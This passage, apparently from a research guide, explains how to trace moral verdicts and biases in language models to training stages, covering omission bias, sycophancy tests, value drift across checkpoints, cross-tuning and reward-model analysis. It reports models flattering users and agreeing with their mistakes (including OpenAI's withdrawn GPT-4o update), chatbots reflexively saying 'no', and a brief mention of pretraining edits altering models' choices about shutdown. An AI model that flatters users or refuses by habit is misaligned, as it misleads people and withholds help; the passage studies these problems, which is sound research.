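These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions. To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had a language model play adherents of five ethical theories, and kept the scenarios in which at least two adherents consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models said "no" to both versions of these scenarios about 30% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random sample of all the scenarios.

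Lee and colleagues also changed how the models reached their answers. Asking the models to reason step by step first, or to state the relevant moral principle in one sentence, reduced the share of double "no" answers. Asking for a tentative answer and then an argument against it increased that share. The team suggests that models lean towards inaction when they answer early and then make up reasons for it. Reasoning first did not solve the problem, since it also produced more double "yes" answers.

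In both versions of Lee and colleagues' questions, "no" means doing nothing. A model that prefers inaction and a model that is merely in the habit of saying "no" therefore get the same result, although Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies. Two more questions about the deer would separate them:

| Situation and question | Wants the deer killed | Wants it left alive | Prefers not to act | Tends to say "no" |
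|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waiting: "Will you **ask** your friend to kill it?" | yes | no | no | no |
| Friend waiting: "Will you keep your friend **waiting**?" | no | yes | yes | no |
| Friend about to act: "Will you **stop** your friend?" | no | yes | no | no |
| Friend about to act: "Will you **let** your friend go ahead?" | yes | no | yes | no |

Let *ask*, *wait*, *stop* and *let* be the shares of "yes" answers to the four questions. Then:

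leaning towards killing = (ask − wait − stop + let) / 2

preference for inaction = (wait + let − ask − stop) / 2

habit of saying "no" = 1 − (ask + wait + stop + let) / 2

Each result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the tendency is absent. Suppose a model says "yes" to the four questions 10%, 40%, 20% and 50% of the time. Someone who asked only the first question would see it refuse to have the deer killed 90% of the time and conclude that it firmly opposes mercy killing. But its leaning on mercy killing is 0, and its refusals come from a preference for inaction (0.3) and a habit of saying "no" (0.4).

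A preference for inaction could be a moral principle, even though the outcomes are the same. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who agrees could reasonably refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. But no moral theory could justify changing one's answer because a question asks whether to stay instead of whether to leave.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both tendencies by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot that Meta made from it, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on about 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot strongly preferred inaction and had a strong habit of saying "no", but the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur's results show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these tendencies,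 so the cause seems to be something in the training that makes a model into a chatbot. The chatbot's apparent moral caution was at least partly an effect of wording that appeared with that training.

The evidence comes from one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the tendencies "likely" come from chatbot training. The base model may also have avoided the biases because it answered nearly at random, which would produce no preference for inaction or for saying "no". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often spread their answers to survey questions evenly, whatever the question. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* gives preliminary evidence that a non-moral bias, a preference for options that gave relatively high rewards in the past, can appear without any fine-tuning.

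Training could produce a contradiction that nobody wanted, because an annotator usually judges the answers to one question at a time. Advice to stay on the call and advice to leave it may each look sensible, and only someone who saw both would notice the conflict. Maier, one of the study's authors, told Dolan that collecting people's ratings of answers is not enough to detect such biases, and that developers need to test for inconsistency directly.

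### Changing the user's opinion

To test for sycophancy, the investigator asks a moral question three times: once neutrally, once from a user who thinks the act is wrong, and once from a user who thinks it is fine. A simple measure is the swing:

swing = P("wrong" | user thinks it wrong) − P("wrong" | user thinks it fine)

Suppose a model calls fish farming wrong in 70% of its answers when the user gives no opinion, 90% when the user condemns it and 35% when the user defends it. The two opinions produce rates 55 points apart, one 20 points above neutral and the other 35 below. Percentages can mislead here because they have little room to move near 0 or 100. Measured in odds, the two effects are nearly equal, since the critic's opinion multiplied the odds of "wrong" by 3.9 and the defender's divided them by 4.3. This model leans towards calling fish farming wrong, and users' opinions shift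 its answers about equally in both directions. A model that shifted only towards one side's opinions would be showing a slant as well as sycophancy.

The method goes back to work at Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users asked for comments on an argument, the assistants praised the same argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. On factual questions, accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Factual questions make the test easy to interpret because they have a right answer, so any move towards the user's mistake makes the response less accurate.

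Medical diagnoses can also be scored against a correct answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compares simulated consultations with and without a wrong diagnosis from the patient. The wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 39.0 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of the models' errors that matched the patient's ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5, compared with a third expected by chance. Counting these matches is also useful for testing moral verdicts, because it distinguishes a model that follows the user's opinion from one that is only confused by it.

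Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so an investigator needs another way to show that the model has gone wrong. One way is to check whether it judges a dispute consistently when each side tells the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, presented 11 models with moral conflicts, each told first from one party's side and then from the other's. In 48% of cases the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. Those answers are inconsistent, whichever person was at fault.

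A test of whether a model sides with whoever describes a quarrel has to keep the facts the same. People leave out what embarrasses them, so two genuine accounts of a quarrel may describe different events, and a careful judge might side with each narrator based on what that person said. The safest version uses one set of facts and changes only which person is "I". The investigator should also include disputes in which one side is clearly to blame, because in many quarrels nobody did anything wrong and reassuring both people is correct.

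Developers can easily miss sycophancy. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the standard tests before release and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Because users like being agreed with, their approval could not have revealed the problem, though OpenAI might have found it by asking the model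 the same question on behalf of two people who disagree.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

People's answers also change with how a question is presented. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) reports that people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave a suspect a higher guilt rating when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Such results don't show that jurors have no views about guilt, so a model's shift should be compared with people's shift on the same questions. This is why the gap between 4.6 points and 9.8 to 33.7 points in Cheung and colleagues' data is informative.

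A bias that people share may be useful. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that one way to decide whether a model should keep a bias is to see how well it works in practice. A developer might defend some preference for inaction on those grounds, because a chatbot gets only one person's version of events and can't check it. But the developer would have to show that the preference leads to good outcomes, and the defence would not cover a habit of saying "no".

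Rewording a dilemma sometimes changes its substance, and then the verdict should change too. A law-abiding person who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do so for their own child. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* changed dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule by making the benefits of breaking it explicit, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

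The added details shifted people's answers too. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). This order is tentative because the survey covered so few scenarios. Most models, by contrast, responded most to explicit benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas also did not predict agreement on how much the added details should matter. A model can therefore match people's verdicts on a standard survey but differ from them once a scenario includes family ties or vivid suffering.

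A model's verdict may also change too little when the meaning of a scenario changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of scenarios that greatly changed their meaning, and found notable differences between the models' responses and people's, even for Centaur. A good test set therefore includes rewordings that preserve the meaning, to check whether the verdict is stable, and rewordings that alter a morally relevant fact, to check whether the verdict depends on the facts at all.

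A user who says "I think fish farming is fine, because fish can't feel pain" gives both an opinion and a reason, so a model that changes its verdict may be responding to the reason. To find out, the investigator can attribute the same reason to the user, to the user's neighbour, or to nobody. If the verdict changes by the same amount each time, the reason caused the change. If it changes only when the user endorses the reason, the model is being sycophantic.

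A bare opinion can be handled in the same way. Other people's moral opinions may be some evidence, since they might have noticed something the model missed. But then "my neighbour thinks it's fine" should count about as much as "I think it's fine". If the model shifts more for the user's opinion than for the neighbour's, the difference is hard to justify unless the user is in a better position to know, as a patient is about how much pain is bearable.

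### A slant that passes both tests

A model's moral verdict can stay the same however the question is worded and whoever is asking, and still come from a training artifact. Suppose that annotators disliked fish farming and always preferred the answer that condemned it. The resulting model would condemn fish farming consistently, and rewording the question or changing the user would not distinguish it from a model that had applied a principle about suffering.

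Training can also make verdicts steadier without making them better, as happened with De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' self-judging model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports a similar effect without any training. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B that corresponded to each kind of added detail. Pushing the activity along or against that direction made the model's verdicts more or less sensitive to the detail, and the model lost only 1 to 3 percentage points on general tests of ability. The researchers could make the verdicts less sensitive to a victim's suffering, for example, without giving the model a better reason for them.

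## Finding the training stage at which the view appeared

If a verdict survives rewording and a change of user, the investigator can ask when the model acquired it. This means putting the same questions to saved checkpoints, in order of training, and looking for the one at which the verdict first appears. Suppose that an open model's answers about fish farming came out like this:

| Checkpoint | "Wrong" | Noncommittal | "Fine" |
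|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| After SFT | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| After DPO | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The balance of the model's answers had already shifted against fish farming during SFT, before the share of condemning answers more than doubled during DPO. Among the answers that took a side, 40% condemned fish farming in the base model and 64% did after SFT. The first column hardly shows this shift because the model had also learned to avoid taking sides. An investigator who counts only condemning answers would attribute the view to DPO and overlook SFT, where at least part of the change occurred.

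### Questioning a base model

A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question or the rest of a forum thread. To get answers, Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question and let the model write freely. The answers read like online posts. When asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities, the base version of Llama 3 8B wrote an argument that they should, ending with "Let us know in the comments below."

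A base model may answer a moral question with a plausible blog post, and on another try it may produce a post written as if by someone who disagrees. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of the model's leaning. The investigator should ask the question many times and treat the share of answers that reach each verdict as the model's leaning.

Another method is to put a few sample questions and answers before the real one, so that the model picks up the format. The samples should be on unrelated subjects and vary in their answers, since a run of "yes" answers would encourage another "yes". Control questions with obvious answers also help. If the base model rates cruelty for fun no worse than arriving late, it probably isn't responding to the content of the questions, so its middling rating of fish farming shouldn't be read as a moderate opinion.

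Assistants normally receive a question as a user's message in a conversation, while base models receive plain text, so a difference between their verdicts could come from either the training or the format. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving every checkpoint the plain-text version of the question and also giving the later checkpoints the conversational version.

### Following stances through fine-tuning

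*Value Drifts* applies this approach to the training of four base models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Its test set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. For each answer, GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that it supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers then averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found them consistent with their own judgment.

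Two numbers summarize how a stance changes between the start and the end of a training stage:

drift magnitude = P(stance) at the end − P(stance) at the start

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its peak (or low point) ÷ total steps

A stance is close to its highest or lowest value in a stage when it falls within the 95% confidence interval of that value. Suppose a model condemns fish farming with probability 0.30 before SFT, 0.55 after 100 steps, 0.68 after 200, 0.70 at its peak and 0.69 at the end of the 1,000 steps. The drift magnitude is 0.39, the change from start to end. If the interval around the peak runs from 0.66 to 0.74, the drift time is 0.2, because the stance is within the interval after 200 of the 1,000 steps.

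The 0.38 rise in neutral answers on immigration mentioned earlier is the drift magnitude for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after training on WildChat, compared with 0.01 after training on Alpaca. WildChat had a larger effect on abortion answers, raising neutrality by 0.73 as support fell by 0.30 and opposition by 0.43. The resulting model typically began its answers by explaining that an AI language model has no personal opinions.

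Almost all the drift times for WildChat are 0.09, which is about as low as the measure could go. The researchers saved only about eleven checkpoints per run, and 0.09 corresponds to the first. The change therefore happened somewhere in the first 500 steps, or 64,000 examples. Finding which examples caused it would require saving checkpoints much more often at the beginning.

The models moved towards the stances in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues collected the examples in each dataset that resembled their test questions and classified them in the same way. In WildChat 62.8% were neutral, and in Alpaca 61.9% were supportive. They suggest that synthetic datasets such as Alpaca are too agreeable in general. Agreeableness may not be the whole explanation, because it would not lower support for the death penalty. In the small Llama model, Alpaca lowered that support by 0.07, while raising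 support for abortion and immigration by 0.15 each and for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.23. Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which Santurkar and colleagues had found to be generally liberal, so the small model may have picked up its views from that model.

Stance labels can also mislead. Alpaca also raised the small model's measured support for the topic "racism" by 0.13, probably because the label is ambiguous, since an answer counted as support may favor discussing racism or fighting it. An investigator should read a sample of the answers behind any drift before describing it as a change of view.

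### Why preference optimization changed so little

The researchers then continued training with three preference optimization methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and SimPO. PPO is a standard way to train a model against a separate reward model. SimPO trains directly on comparisons between answers, as DPO does, but without reference to the starting model, and it requires the preferred answer to score higher than the other by a set margin. The comparisons came from two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

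Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused little or no drift. Their abortion results support that, since none of the three methods moved any stance by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback, compared with 0.73 during SFT. Their climate change results fit the conclusion less well, because SimPO lowered neutrality by 0.24 and raised support by 0.27, about as large as any change from SFT on WildChat on this topic.

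They attribute the small changes to the value gap, the difference in stance between the preferred and the rejected answer. They measured it as the straight-line distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. The distance is √2, or about 1.41, if one answer is certain to support abortion and the other is certain to oppose it, and 0 if both are equally neutral. Most pairs in both datasets were close to 0, so training on them did little to push the models toward either side.

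To test this explanation, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and another set with the labels reversed. The table shows how much this training changed the probability of the preferred stance in the small Llama model, starting from its WildChat version.

| Topic | Preferred answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
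|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Supportive | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposed | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | Supportive | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposed | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Supportive | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Opposed | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

When the preferred and rejected responses expressed widely different values, DPO could push the model to either side of an issue. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO mainly amplifies stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. That holds for immigration, but on abortion DPO produced opposition as easily as support. The earlier lack of drift was therefore largely due to the data.

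The comparison between methods is less certain. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for departing from the starting model, and they found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. But DPO's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers varied other settings but report no test of this one, so part of DPO's stronger effect may come from its larger steps. PPO also changed stances substantially when it started from a model trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. The paper gives identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions of that experiment, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

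### Why Olmo 3's values did change

Olmo 3's values changed a lot during preference optimization (DPO). Researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter version after pretraining, SFT on step-by-step reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. They used 43,960 requests, each of which set two values against each other, from a list of 265 values such as "trauma responsiveness", "luxury" and "intellectual property rights". Another model rated from 0 to 6 how much Olmo's answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher rating won. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins into a score for each value, and ranked the values by score.

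The model's ranking of values changed substantially during SFT on instructions and again during DPO. It changed less during SFT on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, where a program checked the answers without using anyone's preferences. The base model complied with harmful requests, as a text predictor would. SFT, whose data included safety examples, moved cautious values up the ranking. DPO then moved them down and raised values such as "goal orientation".

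Many of these changes may come from a single change in how often the model refuses requests. For a value like "intellectual property rights", the answer that favours it most is often a refusal to help, so a model that starts refusing more, for any reason, will rise on dozens of values at once. The researchers calculated the share of each value's most favourable sample answers that were refusals and compared these shares with the rankings of 12 commercial models. The correlation was strong for many of them, positive for the Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When the researchers rewrote the test so that neither the requests nor the sample answers led to refusals, related values still moved together, but less. Before concluding that a model acquired a moral view during DPO, an investigator should therefore check whether it began to refuse more or less often during that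 stage.

This also helps to explain why Olmo 3 and the models in *Value Drifts* behaved so differently. *Value Drifts* measured stances on contested political questions, while the Olmo 3 study measured a ranking in which willingness to comply plays a large part. Comparisons between a helpful answer and a refusal can change that willingness without changing a model's stance on abortion. The results with HH-RLHF support this explanation, since it barely moved the Llama model's stance on abortion, but DPO on parts of it made Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint noticeably less cautious. Rankings can also exaggerate change, because small shifts reorder values whose scores are close together. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the synthetic experiments had already shown that DPO can move a stance when the pairs differ on it.

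The Olmo researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. In one method, they recorded the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and took the difference as the direction in which that pair pushes the model. They found a direction for each value in the same way, using sample answers that favour or oppose it. The more closely the dataset's average direction matched a value's direction, the more they expected that value to rise relative to the others.

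The predicted and actual orders were positively correlated for most of the models tested. Predictions from 1% of the data were about as good as predictions from all of it, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread through the dataset. But much of this success may again come just from predicting whether the model would become more or less cautious.

The method failed on the part of HH-RLHF meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers there were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that the model would become more cautious, but it became less cautious. Even the preferred answers were less safe than what the model would already have said, so making them more probable made the model less safe. An investigator who inspects comparison data should therefore also look at the answers the model gave before it was trained on that data.

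### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Checkpoints show when a view appeared in one model, but not whether the same fine-tuning would have produced it in a different base model. To test this with cross-tuning, the investigator fine-tunes each of two base models separately on each of two datasets, then checks whether the view depends on the base model or the dataset.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) introduced the technique in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using it to trace 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The base models were OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the Olmo models above, and Google's T5-11B. The datasets were Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. For each bias, they compared the model's responses to a neutral question and to one containing the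 biasing element, and scaled the difference to between −1 and 1.

They chose these models because normal fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, both base models scored close to 0, while the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the fine-tuned OLMo −0.32. After the swap, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. The bias became visible during fine-tuning, but the base model mostly determined its direction.

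Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the groups overlap. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when they were grouped by dataset, and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is low, and the groups overlapped a good deal.

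The experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining text from those of model design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which might have left more of the base model intact. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and on another dataset of conversations.

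Also, none of this concerned moral verdicts. For those, *Value Drifts* contains what amounts to a cross-tuning experiment, because its researchers trained the same base models on both WildChat and Alpaca. The change in the probability of a neutral answer on abortion was:

| Base model | Trained on WildChat | Trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.58 | 0.04 |

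Here the dataset matters far more than the base model. One likely reason is that fine-tuning data contains many examples of how to answer a question about abortion, but few of how to respond to an anchor. If so, the fine-tuning data might determine explicit positions and habits like hedging, while the base model has more influence on subtler patterns of judgment. The two studies also measured different things. These figures are changes from the base model, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared scores after fine-tuning.

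Random variation is a problem for both approaches. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another, and averaging over the runs gave steadier results. A small change between two checkpoints from a single run may therefore be due to chance, and the most direct way to check is to repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

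### Looking inside the fine-tuned model

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares base and fine-tuned models on the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the person responsible cared equally little in both cases. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10, in 40 scenarios with harmful effects and 40 with beneficial ones. The difference between the two average ratings measures the size of the Knobe effect.

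| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people in an earlier experiment showed a difference of 3.15 on some of the same scenarios. The effect is weak in every base model and strong after fine-tuning, but the model experiment compares only the first and last checkpoints, so it can't show whether SFT or preference optimization was responsible. The base models also gave middling ratings on average (Llama's were 5.59 for harmful effects and 5.35 for beneficial ones), as they would if they produced numbers without using the scenario.

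The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. They ran the same scenario through both versions, replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the base model's, and let the remaining layers finish. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing the activity at the most effective layer reduced the difference to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in the smaller Gemma.

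Raimondi and colleagues say this removes the bias without harming the model, because average scores on four general tests fell by about 1% or less. But some individual scores changed more. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, not far above the base model's 42.6%. Its scores on two other tests rose, also towards the base model's. These shifts are expected because the procedure in effect joins the early layers of the base model to the later layers of the fine-tuned one. This undoes much of the fine-tuning, and the Knobe effect disappears with it. The result still shows that the later fine-tuned layers can't produce the effect from the base model's activity alone.

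### Latent views and slanted text

Raimondi and colleagues argue that the asymmetry was already latent in the base models, because the models learned from text written by people, and that fine-tuning amplified it by rewarding consistent answers. But they found that the base models' internal activity hardly differed between harmful and beneficial scenarios, which is as consistent with the tendency being absent as with it being suppressed. Cheung and colleagues found a habit of saying "no" in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model, and that habit could also have been either latent in the base model or absent from it.

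Cross-tuning, which fine-tunes several base models on several datasets, can help show whether a view came from the base model or the fine-tuning data. If a base model condemns fish farming after fine-tuning on each of several datasets that never mention animals, the view was probably latent in that model. If the view appears only after fine-tuning on one dataset, and other base models trained on that dataset also show it, the dataset is the more likely cause. In some cases both contribute, as when a dataset merely teaches the model to state opinions plainly and so reveals a leaning it already had. Later training can also hide a view. A model that learns from WildChat to say that it has no opinions may still lean one way when the format doesn't let it hedge.

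Finding a moral view in the base model does not make the view less likely to be a training artifact. Tice and colleagues changed their base models' choices about shutdown and power by altering about 1% of the pretraining text. A base model might condemn fish farming because animal-welfare campaigners write more about it online than fish farmers do. Or it might have learned from millions of ordinary descriptions of pain that suffering matters, and extended this to fish. In either case, the model would condemn fish farming from the first checkpoint onwards.

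A verdict that first appears during preference optimization is also hard to classify. For example, annotators who dislike fish farming could have directly taught the model to object to it, or annotators who never saw a question about fish could have rewarded concern for suffering in other cases. The checkpoints would look the same either way, so researchers could tell which had happened only by examining the preference comparisons.

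## Examining the reward model for unintended preferences

If the checkpoints show that a moral view grew stronger during preference optimization, the investigator can look for the cause in the reward model. Anyone with a copy of it can score any answers they choose and compare the scores.

### From the annotators' choices to a score

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its weights until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. That means minimizing the following sum over all the comparisons:

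loss = − Σ ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose that annotators compare answers that condemn fish farming with equally well-written answers that defend it, and choose the condemnation in 55 of every 100 comparisons. Let d be the condemning answer's score minus the defending answer's score. The formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers the condemnation as P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so the loss for 100 comparisons is −55 ln P − 45 ln(1 − P). The loss is smallest when P = 0.55, which gives d = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The annotators' mild preference thus becomes a small, constant advantage for condemning answers in the reward model's scores.

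### From a score to the chatbot's answers

The earlier example of RLHF assumed that training runs all the way to its optimum. In full, the formula behind it is:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high-scoring answers. It equals 1 divided by the penalty strength in that example, so a penalty of 0.2 corresponds to a β of 5.

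A gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of condemnation by e^(0.20β). Starting from a model that condemns fish farming in half of its answers, the results are:

| β | Answers that condemn fish farming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |

At β = 1 the chatbot matches its annotators, and at higher values it exaggerates their tilt.

The same formula shows what happens to any other trait of the answers, including traits that nobody meant to reward. Let g measure the trait, for instance 1 for an answer that condemns fish farming and 0 for one that doesn't. Writing p for an answer's old probability and r for its reward, the average of g after training is:

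average of g = Σ p g e^(βr) / Σ p e^(βr)

Differentiating this with respect to β, using the quotient rule, gives the average of g × r minus the average of g times the average of r. That is the covariance of g and r, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to score higher. At β = 0 these averages run over the starting model's own answers, so for a small β:

change in the average of g ≈ β × covariance(g, r)

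For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is s(1 − s) times the gap in average reward, where s is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. In the fish example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. The rule correctly predicts a rise of 5 percentage points at β = 1. It predicts 25 points at β = 5, where the true rise is 23, and 50 points at β = 10, where the true rise is 38, because it holds only for weak optimization.

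Because of the factor s(1 − s), training against a reward model changes a model's answers little when the starting model nearly always answers the same way. If the model condemned fish farming in only 2% of its answers, the same gap at β = 5 would raise the figure to 5%. This may help explain why PPO barely moved the WildChat-trained models of Bhatia and colleagues, which rarely took sides, but substantially shifted some stances in a model trained on Alpaca.

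Under strong optimization, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the averages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this with a case that can be illustrated numerically. Suppose that every condemning answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 defending answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. Condemning answers score far higher on average, and training at optimization strength β = 1 raises their share from 50% to 70%. But at β = 3, the rare high-scoring defences become much more common, and the share of condemning answers falls from 50% to 20%. An investigator should therefore compare the best-scoring answers on each side as well as the averages.

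Real training only approximates these formulas, because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and developers stop training long before the optimum. The formulas predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the covariance result to users who state a false belief, with agreement as the trait. Agreement can gain a score advantage only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The researchers show that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), are above zero, where P is the probability of that choice.

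Counting how often agreement wins isn't enough, because agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than the corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections.

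The tilt towards agreement depends on the user's view, so it differs from a slant towards one side of an issue. Annotators may reward one answer for supporting a user who condemns fish farming and another for supporting a user who defends it. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that sharing the user's mistake is a worse problem when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

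Researchers tested whether public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Because the corrections scored higher on most questions, an average over all of them could have hidden the problem. The researchers produced the two sets by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and the sets may also have differed in tone or confidence, so some of the gap may not be due to agreement itself.

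The researchers then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They used best-of-N sampling, drawing N answers to each question from a model trained with SFT but not preference optimization and keeping the answer with the highest score. As N grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The method needs no retraining, and an investigator can also use it to study a moral verdict.

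The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. Developers would subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) over the others)

If every agreeing answer scored 0.20 more than every other answer, the penalty would be 0.20. When the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. The researchers did not train a model with this correction, and it applies only to questions where the user's belief is false. Developers can't use it directly on a moral dispute, because they would first have to decide which moral beliefs are false.

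### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An investigator who tests for agreement must already suspect it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a method that can reveal preferences nobody thought to look for. They took ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public ranking, and used each one to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3.

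Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some names for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that, in the comparison data, such words appear mainly in answers that annotators rejected as hateful. The reward models would then have learned to penalize the words themselves. If so, the low scores are purely a training artifact and don't reflect a judgment about the groups. This explanation is plausible, but the developers documented their training data too poorly to confirm it.

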